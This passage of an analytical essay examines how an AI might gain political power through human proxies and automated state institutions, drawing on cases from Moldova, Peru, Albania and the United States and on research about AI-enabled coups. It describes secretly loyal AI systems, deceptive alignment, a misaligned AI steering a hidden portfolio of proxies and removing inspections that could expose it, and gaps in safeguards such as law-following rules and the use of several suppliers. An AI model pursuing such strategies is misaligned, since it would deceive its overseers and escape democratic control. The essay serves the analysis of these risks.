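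The Democrats had single-digit ratings a few months before the February 2019 election. They then took 30 percent of the seats, a result that the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Anatomy of a Fraud* (2019) presents as suspicious. They still needed a partner to govern. The Socialists had worked with Plahotniuc before, in return for a small share of the benefits and being left alone, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moldova's Regime Change*.

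In June the Socialists instead formed a majority with a pro-Western bloc that had campaigned against Plahotniuc. *Moldova heads towards political crisis again* (Ernst, 2020) credits the United States, the European Union and Russia with brokering the deal. The Constitutional Court, which had usually sided with Plahotniuc, declared the new government unlawful. Foreign governments recognized it anyway, and within about a week Plahotniuc had left the country and the court had withdrawn its rulings.

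Plahotniuc kept some of his deputies, but a sponsor who buys legislators between elections still needs voters to re-elect them. Many of the deputies who had changed sides in 2015 and 2016 returned to parliament in 2019 as Democrats. When the party tried to free itself from his influence, they left it for two parties that Socor links to Plahotniuc and another fugitive billionaire. By June 2020 the Democrats had fallen from 29 seats to 13. But Socor thought the larger of the two parties, which was new, might not win any seats on its own at the next election because its patrons were so unpopular.

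A Moldovan court sentenced Plahotniuc to 19 years in prison in 2026 for bank fraud, money laundering and taking part in a criminal organization, as The Insider's *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc* (2026) reports. An appeals court began hearing the case in October, and prosecutors want 25 years, according to Timpul.md's *Dosarul „Frauda bancară”* (2026).

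### Ivanishvili and Georgian Dream

Bidzina Ivanishvili has kept control of a government for much longer. When he founded the Georgian Dream party in 2012, the fortune he had made in Russia equaled more than a third of Georgia's annual output. His coalition won that year's election, and he served as prime minister for about a year before resigning in November 2013. He took no further government post, although he later returned to lead the party. Five people served as prime minister over the next eleven years. Two of them had worked for his companies, and most observers believed that Ivanishvili made the important decisions.

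Georgian voters knew that Georgian Dream was Bidzina Ivanishvili's party, so his support was only partly borrowed. In 2016, the party won 115 of the 150 seats in parliament, two more than it needed to amend the constitution alone, with just under 49 percent of the party-list vote.

Some politicians he had backed turned against him. Giorgi Gakharia resigned as prime minister in 2021 and founded an opposition party. Salome Zourabichvili, who had won the presidency in 2018 with Georgian Dream's support, vetoed its law on "foreign agents" in 2024. Neither did him much harm, because his party controlled parliament, which could choose another prime minister and override the president's veto. A sponsor who depended on a single politician instead of controlling a party would have no replacement if that politician turned disloyal.

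### Successors who turned on their sponsors

Some presidents who reach a term limit install a loyal successor instead of changing the constitution, as Versteeg and colleagues record in their survey. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa backed Lenín Moreno, his former vice president, who won the presidency in 2017 with 51 percent of the vote. Within months Moreno stripped his own vice president, Jorge Glas, of his duties. Glas was a close ally of Correa and had held the post since 2013. In February 2018 Moreno held a referendum in which almost two thirds of voters restored a limit on re-election, which barred Correa from running again.

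Angola's José Eduardo dos Santos had more protection. After 38 years as president, he handed the office to his defense minister, João Lourenço, in 2017, but remained head of the ruling party. His daughter ran the state oil company and his son ran the sovereign wealth fund. Lourenço dismissed the daughter within two months and the son soon afterwards. In 2018, Lourenço also replaced dos Santos as head of the party. A court later sentenced the son to five years in prison.

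Economists would call this a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent with their own interests, and normally controls the agent with a contract or the threat of dismissal. Once in office, the successor has the legal power to appoint officials and command the police. The sponsor can't sue over a broken promise to obey, and often can't reveal the promise without admitting to wrongdoing.

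Regular payments keep an agent loyal only while the agent expects them to continue. If a legislator receives $20,000 a month and the arrangement has a 95 percent chance of surviving each month to the next, the expected number of payments is 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, worth $400,000 in total. If a scandal cuts that chance to 50 percent, the legislator can expect only two payments, worth $40,000. Fear that the arrangement will collapse can therefore help cause its collapse, which may be why Peru's television owners deserted Montesinos so quickly.

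Not every successor defects. Dmitry Medvedev returned Russia's presidency to Vladimir Putin after four years. But Putin had been prime minister throughout, with the legal powers of that office and the loyalty of the security services, so he did not have to rely on a promise alone.

Montesinos had staff transcribing the news around the clock to check that television owners were keeping their side of the bargain. An AI could watch thousands of proxies for much less money, but it might lack his power to punish people through the police and the courts. Without that power, it would depend on money, secrets or its usefulness, and a politician who valued its advice could perhaps get similar advice from a competitor's system.

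### A portfolio of human proxies

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes that an AI could manage this risk by backing many people at once, then shifting its support to those who made progress. A superintelligence would probably have quicker routes to power, but the essay argues that this one must be possible because people have already used it. Hitler, Lenin and Stalin still had to work with other people, yet they could order their subjects to build almost anything. An AI that directed such a ruler could have people build whatever it would need to manage without them later.

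The essay followed a debate between its author and a friend, who thought that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which people adapt to new methods of manipulation and rivals push back against anyone gaining too much. A reader adds that if AI makes everyone more persuasive, more people will compete for power, which could spread it more evenly. This objection is strong where many politicians have similar AI systems, but weaker if one system is far ahead of the others.

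Another difficulty is luck, since Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening. The author answers that an AI can also wait, and that advanced AI will cause crises, for example through unemployment. The author also points out that openly ambitious people are much more common among dictators than in the general population, so dictators must have pursued power deliberately and with some success. That shows ambition helps, but if only one in ten thousand such people becomes a dictator, nearly all of those an AI might back would still fail, as the author partly concedes.

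The portfolio of proxies is meant to solve this, but it also raises the risk of exposure. If each proxy independently has a 1 percent chance of reaching high office, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. But if each also has a 2 percent chance of exposing the arrangement, the chance that at least one does so is about 87 percent, and a single exposure can bring down the whole network, as one tape did to Montesinos's.

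The proxies' chances of success aren't independent either, since proxies in the same country may compete for the same office, and a scandal around one would make people suspicious of the rest. An AI could reduce the danger by keeping its proxies ignorant of one another and of its aims, but it would then have to direct them secretly and would lose much of its ability to tell them what to do.

The author's first targets would be the heads of AI companies, who already expect good things from AI and are proud of the systems they built. About a billion people talk to their companies' models, which also write code that runs almost everywhere. Company heads are appointed rather than elected, so persuading one would not bring votes or public office, but it could provide a way to influence people who have both.

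### A chief executive who becomes the power behind the president

A detailed scenario by some AI forecasters begins with such a person. The chief executive of the leading American AI company arranges for its systems to be secretly loyal to the executive. The most advanced of them writes the executive's speeches and social media posts, and gives advice on how to dress. It does similar work for other ambitious people, but slightly worse, and sometimes sabotages the executive's rivals at important moments. It also adjusts social media feeds so that good stories about the executive spread further than bad ones.

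In the scenario, a politician with close ties to the executive wins the 2028 presidential election and appoints the executive as a special adviser. The executive gradually replaces the president's other advisers with loyalists. By the end, the president still holds the formal powers of the office, but foreign governments negotiate with the executive first.

This is a human-led seizure of power, and it assumes the AI really does serve the executive. The forecasters note that an AI exploiting the executive and planning to turn on them later would look the same from outside. They also assume that nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has and that no rival company is close behind. Their guesses at the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, if AI does not take over by itself, ranged from 2 to 20 percent.

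One reader of the scenario doubts that slight sabotage and slightly biased media could raise the executive's odds more than tenfold, which would turn a chance of one in a thousand into only about one in a hundred. The reader compares the AI with TikTok, which probably could not have put a strongly pro-Chinese candidate into power a few years ago by adjusting its feed. Many forces push for different people to hold power, and the people who were losing would easily notice a larger push.

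Another reader objects that nudging large groups is different from getting a particular person to do a particular thing. Researchers have studied mass persuasion a good deal, but we can infer little from their results about controlling individuals. Montesinos did control individuals, but he struck a separate bargain with each of them, backed by cash and often by a tape.

The scenario's author replies that the AI would be millions of coordinated copies rather than one adviser, that it would be well informed about what everyone involved wants, and that the executive starts out rich and prominent. The first reader accepts that an AI with vastly superhuman political skill would probably succeed. So they mostly disagree about how much political skill an AI will have and how far skill alone can shift the balance of power, and neither has evidence that would settle the disagreement.

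### What politicians use AI for now

Politicians already take advice from AI. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. Critics replied that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

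AI has also drafted laws. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councilor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. All 36 councilors approved it before he revealed that ChatGPT had written it. By his account, the draft included useful ideas he hadn't asked for, such as a deadline for the city to replace a meter.

Of these examples, this comes closest to concealed direction, because the other councilors voted without knowing where the provisions came from. But Rosário had chosen the subject, read the draft and decided to introduce it. Nothing suggests that ChatGPT had an aim beyond answering his request, and in the other two cases the politicians also asked the questions.

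The risk would grow if many politicians came to rely on the same assistant and stopped checking its work. A consistent slant in its briefings or drafts could then affect many offices without any of the politicians knowing there was something to expose. Asking a second, unrelated system the same question is an easy way to notice a slant, unless both systems share it. Politicians could also reject the advice, so a slant would work best on technical questions they didn't much care about.

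### AI companies' money in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry's super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and took much of its money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

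They spent the most in the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, an author of the state's main AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future may have frightened some legislators away from writing AI laws, but the candidate who won did not clearly differ from Bores on the subject.

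In the general election, AI groups spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham in South Carolina, the most they spent on any competitive race. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 to 46.7 percent. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The money may have hurt her by linking her to an unpopular industry, but it was a bad year for Republicans, and most of those whom AI groups backed in close races also lost.

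Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Backing safe candidates can make a donor look powerful. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that set the pattern for the AI groups. Fairshake backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, including all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

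White argues that much of such a group's influence in Congress comes from legislators' fear of it. If so, the group might buy cooperation even from politicians it did nothing to elect, as long as they believe it could defeat them. That belief is harder to sustain after a bad election. According to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the next morning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

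Neither this spending nor politicians' use of chatbots shows an AI directing anyone. People chose the candidates and paid for the ads, and the two networks had opposite goals and backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district. The results suggest that an AI with a large budget could not count on buying elections, especially if voters knew where the money came from. They are weaker evidence about secret payments to officeholders, the method Montesinos used.

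### What a proxy can provide

A proxy provides legal authority better than it provides the other three things a constituency gives a leader. A minister's signature has the same force whoever wrote the document, and officials who carry out a lawful-looking order rarely need to know whose idea it was. Legal authority usually brings compliance, though officials may hesitate if they learn that the minister is taking instructions from somebody else.

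Votes and freedom from mass resistance are much less secure for the sponsor, because they depend on the public's support for the proxy. Voters support a politician for their own reasons, and the sponsor can use that support only for things those voters will tolerate. In March 2023, Georgian Dream withdrew its first bill on "foreign agents" after large protests in Tbilisi. It passed a very similar law a year later despite more large protests, so public opposition delayed the law but did not stop it. If the partnership is exposed, the public can also turn against both the politician and the sponsor, as happened in Peru.

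How much this would restrict an AI depends on what it wants. Few voters follow the rules on government software contracts or on who may inspect an AI company's systems, so a proxy could change those rules without losing many votes. A proxy who closed hospitals to free up electricity for data centers would lose a great many. A misaligned AI would therefore get the most from its proxies while its requests were small and technical. Some of those requests could still matter a great deal, for example if they removed inspections that might have exposed the AI.

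Voters have the least control just after an election. Fidesz, for example, replaced Hungary's constitution even as its popularity fell. A proxy with a similar majority could help an AI a great deal in one term, and one who did not plan to run again would have even less reason to worry about voters. But most of the members of parliament who had to pass the laws would want to be re-elected, and in Zambia and Malawi such members helped to stop presidents from their own party.

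## Doing without supporters through automated institutions

A politician who acts for an AI still needs legislators, officials and soldiers to go along, and any of them can refuse. Fewer people could refuse if public institutions were automated, meaning that AI systems did most of the work instead of human staff. A ruler could then get compliance without having earned it.

### Replacing soldiers, officials and workers

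Rulers have always depended on soldiers to fight, officials to run the ministries and workers to produce the wealth the state taxes. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this dependence spreads power through society, and that rulers would no longer be dependent if AI could do all of this work. A ruler could then act without these people's consent and later replace even the allies who helped with the takeover.

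AI systems with "singular loyalty" would openly obey one person or a small group. In one hypothetical case, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without a clear rule for which comes first. If the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots will carry it out, even though nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them. A demand for obedient machines can sound reasonable because the head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces. The threat of war may also cut testing short.

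The machines would not have to make up the whole army. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such small groups can succeed if the rest of the army does not intervene.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone other than the institution they appear to serve. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is the head of an AI company, as in the forecasters' scenario about a chief executive who comes to control a president. The executive could have the company's AI systems build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into their successors, until loyal systems were working in the ministries and the army. Researchers have trained models to hide their goals, but as of April 2025 that deception was still basic and easy to discover.

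A few people might instead gain exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Forethought uses an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between one million (10^23/10^17) and ten billion (10^23/10^13) copies. The range is so wide that the number is little more than a guess, but even a million copies working day and night would outnumber the British civil service about two to one.

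All of this assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and better than top human experts at the skills that matter for seizing power. Singular and secret loyalties become dangerous mainly once governments and armies have deployed the systems widely. AI has improved a great deal since April 2025, but no government has handed its army or civil service over to it.

The argument about obedience is convincing but limited. In *Tom Davidson*, an interview with Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson said that officials who receive a legally doubtful order can question it or carry it out slowly, whereas a gun fires no matter whom it is pointed at. Machines built to obey would not have held back as South Korea's officers did in December 2024.

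### More staff and fewer objections

Forethought also describes how AI, even without robots, could help a leader dismantle democracy slowly and by legal means. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack staff. Suppose most businesses make some mistake on their taxes, and the tax authority can audit one in a hundred each year. With AI it could audit them all, and the president could then choose which ones to prosecute for political reasons, though each prosecution would be lawful.

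A leader could also use AI to replace officials who might leak or refuse an order. Forethought is especially concerned about this happening in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. A leader with exclusive access to advanced AI could also use it to win elections by larger margins, find legal loopholes and plan how to remove checks without making the intent obvious.

Fidesz found many loopholes with human lawyers. AI would make such skill cheaper, but opponents with equally good systems could spot the loopholes first. A leader would therefore gain an advantage in strategy only if their AI were better than everyone else's. They could gain from using existing powers more fully even without better AI, because only the government has those powers.

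### States that need their citizens less

Forethought describes a danger that involves someone who wants power, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that citizens could lose their influence even if nobody was trying to take it. According to the paper, states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need them. A government that depends on income taxes has a reason to educate people and keep them productive. One that recruits its soldiers and police from the population can't mistreat that population too badly, since those forces might turn on the government or let others overthrow it.

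AI could weaken each of these pressures. If AI systems produced most of the country's output, they would generate most of its tax revenue. If they ran surveillance and policing, the government would have less to fear from protests. Officials would have ordinary reasons to adopt these systems, such as saving money or keeping up with rival states. Politicians might still make decisions in name while relying on AI to draft the laws and interpret them.

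Kulveit and colleagues add that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could make matters worse. The income would protect people who had lost their jobs, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed money from them.

Pensioners are a reason to doubt that this would happen quickly. In many democracies they receive more from the state than they pay in taxes, and they seldom serve in the army, yet politicians are very reluctant to cut pensions because so many pensioners vote. So people can keep their influence without being economically useful, as long as elections are fair and the losers leave office. This is less clear if nobody else is useful either, because pensioners now live among workers and soldiers who also want fair elections.

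### Evidence from oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Political and economic harm often accompanies such income, a pattern political scientists call the resource curse. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the idea to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), arguing that governments and companies that no longer need people's work will have less reason to invest in people.

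Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) studied 113 countries and found that those that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Governments with oil revenue could keep taxes low, spend generously and pay for strong security forces. Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) used data on oil discoveries to estimate that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points below its expected level of democracy after thirty years.

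Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over time, using data going back as far as 1800, because oil states differ from other countries in many ways that have nothing to do with oil. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

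Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in 2014 and found that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980. They attribute the change to the nationalizations of the 1970s, which gave governments profits that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, a country could have a very large AI industry without an intelligence curse, as long as little of the profit went directly to the government.

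Oil also seems to do more to keep autocrats in power than to turn established democracies into autocracies. Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei found that natural resource windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies but made some autocracies harsher. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

There is better evidence that taxation makes citizens pay attention to government. Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighborhoods. People in those neighborhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. This supports one step in the argument, but it does not show that people who already have the vote would stop using it if their taxes fell.

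The resource curse could be stronger or weaker with AI than with oil. Oil money can pay soldiers but can't replace them, so oil rulers still need the loyalty of their armies, and Hugo Chávez spent much of Venezuela's oil windfall on winning popular support. AI could provide both the money and the labor, which might make the curse much stronger. But the leading AI companies are in a rich democracy, and the resource curse is hardest to find in countries like that.

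### Elections that decide less

Hadshar does not expect countries like the United States to abolish the vote. In an interview with Qureshi in December 2025, she described a future in which elections continue but stop mattering much. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies, so the candidates they choose approve of those companies. Few people have jobs, and whoever offers the best state payments wins. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what the public believes.

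Qureshi objected that people had fought for generations to get the vote and would surely resist losing their power. Hadshar replied that many would be getting richer and would go along with it. She expects AI to change the world faster than institutions can respond, while wars and unemployment distract the public. Almost everyone would be worse off if a few people held all the power, but might not notice in time to act together.

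The choice of candidates is a weak point in her scenario. American parties mostly choose them in primaries, where ordinary people vote and outsiders sometimes win. Péter Magyar won in Hungary even under Fidesz's rules. A group that wanted to make elections harmless would have to keep such candidates out year after year, or ensure that they could change little after winning. The second option seems more plausible in an automated state, because a new president would have no experienced staff to turn to if the AI systems in the ministries did not cooperate.

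### Who approves the automation

Somebody with legal authority has to approve the automation before it can free a ruler from needing supporters. Forethought's illustrations include this step without emphasizing it. In one, a "popular president" orders AI systems into the executive branch, and judges under pressure allow it. In another, the head of state's party first wins landslide elections. Both leaders start with popular support and use it to reach a position where they no longer need it.

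An electoral commission is a good test case. Suppose that parliament appoints five commissioners, three chosen by the president's party and two by the opposition, and that they supervise 800 staff. The president wants to replace the staff with AI systems that favor the governing party.

| Step | Who signs | Who can object | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the system | Parliament, then the commission | Opposition members, auditors, losing bidders | Parliament or a court |
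| Dismiss the staff | Three commissioners | The staff, their union, the other two commissioners | A court, or a later commission that can rehire them |
| Write the system's instructions | The commission's chair | Anyone who is able to read them | The commission, with the supplier's help |
| Remove names from the voter register | The commission, on the system's advice | Voters and parties that check the register | The commission or a court, before election day |
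| Announce the result | Three commissioners | Parties with their own copies of the local counts | The constitutional court |
| Install the winner | The officials who administer the oath | Protesters, foreign governments | Whoever the police and army obey |

Before the change, any of 800 employees might have leaked or refused an improper instruction. Afterward, the president mainly needs the cooperation of three commissioners and the supplier's silence. But the commissioners owe their posts to a parliamentary majority elected by voters. If the opposition had won parliament, it could have refused to pay for the system.

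Bias in the voter register would also shift the margin less than one might expect, because the government would lose some of its own voters too. Suppose five million voters are evenly split, with half living in areas that favor the opposition by 60 to 40 and half in areas that favor the government by the same margin. If the system wrongly removes 4 percent of voters in the opposition's areas and 1 percent in the government's, the opposition loses 70,000 votes and the government loses 55,000. If everyone else votes, the government wins by 15,000 votes, or about 0.3 percentage points. A larger purge would shift the margin more, but more people would find their names missing.

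Changing the vote totals could produce any result the president wanted, but local counts may expose the fraud, as they did in Venezuela in 2024. An automated electoral commission would not have protected Nicolás Maduro if the army had changed sides.

The president may need a genuine majority only once, because the contract is harder to cancel after a rigged election. At the start, a court or a new parliament can cancel it and rehire the staff. After a rigged election, the parliament that could cancel it owes its seats to the commission's false result, and the experienced staff have found other jobs.

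Automation replaces compliance more directly than the other three things a constituency provides. It could also make mass resistance less dangerous to a ruler, since AI workers would keep the economy running during a general strike and AI police could break up protests early. But automating institutions requires legal authority, which in a democracy usually comes from votes.

Legal authority may matter less once the automation is complete. A court ruling restrains a president because officials and police act on it. If the systems that had replaced them obeyed the president rather than the court, the president could ignore the ruling, or stay in office after losing an election. Autocrats who already control the law could skip the stage at which they need voters.

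### How far governments had gone by late 2026

Albania went furthest in giving an AI a title. A state agency developed the chatbot Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government later gave it the rank of minister, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would oversee public tenders and assess every bid, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Rama promised that tenders would be completely free of corruption.

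Diella's title gave it no legal authority of its own. The presidential decree that appointed Rama prime minister also made him directly responsible for Diella, as Tirana Times (2025) reports. The government did not explain how the procurement software would work, although it would probably help decide which bids won, according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. Almost a year later, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still said Diella would "eventually" help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders.

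The agency that built Diella reports directly to Rama, Anliker writes in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, and in December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors placed its director and her deputy under house arrest. They suspected the two of belonging to a group that rigged public tenders and threatened competitors. Koha's *Shqiperia krijoi Diellen per ta luftuar korrupsionin* noted the following month that prosecutors had not yet formally charged them and the agency ran much of the state's digital infrastructure.

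Alfapress, relaying a *New York Times* report, asked whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption. Nobody has shown that this happened with Diella. But whoever controls a system that assesses every tender could corrupt them all, whereas a bribed official can corrupt only the tenders that official handles. Rama continued to defend the project, telling the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that it made public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026).

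The Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at eleven US federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), initially led by Elon Musk, used an AI tool to identify contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel, though officials still decided which ones to cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and found that the tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

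Davidson sees DOGE as an early version of the effort to replace officials with obedient machines. The comparison fits DOGE's aim better than its means. About 300,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025, mostly through resignations and dismissals, and AI had not taken over most of their work. Unions and cities persuaded a judge to block the administration's plans for mass layoffs, but the Supreme Court let them proceed in July 2025. The president needed the Court's permission, much as in Forethought's illustration.

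Nobody in the United Arab Emirates had to win an election to automate the drafting of laws. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to draft laws and suggest changes to existing ones, and the government expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent. It also announced that an AI system would join the cabinet in January 2026 as an adviser without a vote. The country's partly elected national council can only advise on federal laws, but its hereditary rulers still have to approve and sign them.

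### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Governments could require their AI systems to obey the law even when a superior orders them to break it. Forethought recommends this, and *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, develops the idea and warns of AI "henchmen" that would commit crimes for whoever they served. A system that refused illegal orders would restore some of the resistance that human officers and officials provide.

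AI officials that followed the law perfectly would do little to stop a legal power grab, however. They would have carried out almost everything Fidesz did with its two-thirds majority, because Fidesz changed the law first. They would also struggle when authorities disagreed about what the law was. When Poland's government refused to publish the Constitutional Tribunal's ruling in 2016, an AI official would have had to decide whether to obey the government or the Tribunal. A leader could also give AI officials false information, or use another AI to search for the legal argument most likely to persuade them.

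Buying AI from several suppliers would make it harder for one company to control the whole government through systems secretly loyal to it, and the systems could monitor one another. But the suppliers might all use the same company's AI to build their products, which could then inherit the same secret loyalty. Having several suppliers also doesn't prevent AI systems from openly obeying the president, if the president can insist that they all obey.

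A government can also drop a supplier that refuses its demands and quickly turn to another. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI said that its agreement contained similar limits, so the episode does not show that competition removed those limits.

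Requiring a person to approve important decisions means that someone can refuse them. Australia's "robodebt" program shows what can happen without that check. From 2015 the government used a simple automated calculation to decide that welfare recipients owed it money, and officials largely stopped reviewing the results. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before a legal challenge led it to abandon the method in 2019.

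But approval can become a formality. An official who has to approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each, and will probably accept whatever the system recommends. For military AI, Forethought suggests that orders should need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with judges able to veto them. This works only if the leader has not chosen all of the officials and judges, and autocrats usually try to do that first.

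Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions will take decades to adopt AI fully, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Diella's first year fits their view. If they are right, voters, courts and engineers will have time to notice and correct problems.

The institutions that are supposed to object are also slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that many institutions follow rigid schedules that could lag behind as technology speeds up. During the pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its trial results. A president might automate a ministry by decree in a few weeks, while a lawsuit against the decree could take years. A president who wants obedience more than good service may not wait until the systems work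 well.

### When the AI acts for itself

An AI that wanted power for itself would not need anyone to give it a secret loyalty. Forethought notes that secret loyalties are closely analogous to deceptive alignment, in which a model learns during training to hide goals its developers never intended. The same audits could help detect both. In one experiment Forethought cites, the teams that could see a model's training data found its hidden objective, but a team that could only question the model did not.

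Such an AI might also find it easier to get approval. The opposition can see who would benefit when a president proposes to automate the electoral commission, but there is no obvious beneficiary to suspect when a finance ministry buys an AI system to process tax returns more cheaply. The minister who signs the contract need not share the system's goals or know that it has any. Governments could carry out most of the automation to save money and compete with other states, without the AI persuading anyone.

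Using several AI suppliers would protect better against a misaligned AI than against a president, because independently built systems might have different hidden goals and no reason to help one another, whereas all of them might obey the same president. A rule that AI must follow the law would protect less well against a misaligned AI, which might follow the law only until it could safely stop.

Humans could also lose power without any AI gaining it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that AI can disrupt this ability without taking control itself. A government would lose control in this way if its tax, police and legal systems each worked as intended but no minister understood them well enough to change them.

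An AI that did seek power would still hold no public office. A president who controlled an automated army could rule openly. An AI that tried to do the same would lose any authority it had gained through ministers and would have to rely on force, while still needing people to operate power stations and repair data centers. Until machines could do that work too, the AI would have good reason to leave elections, courts and ministers in place, because people would keep obeying decisions signed by a minister.
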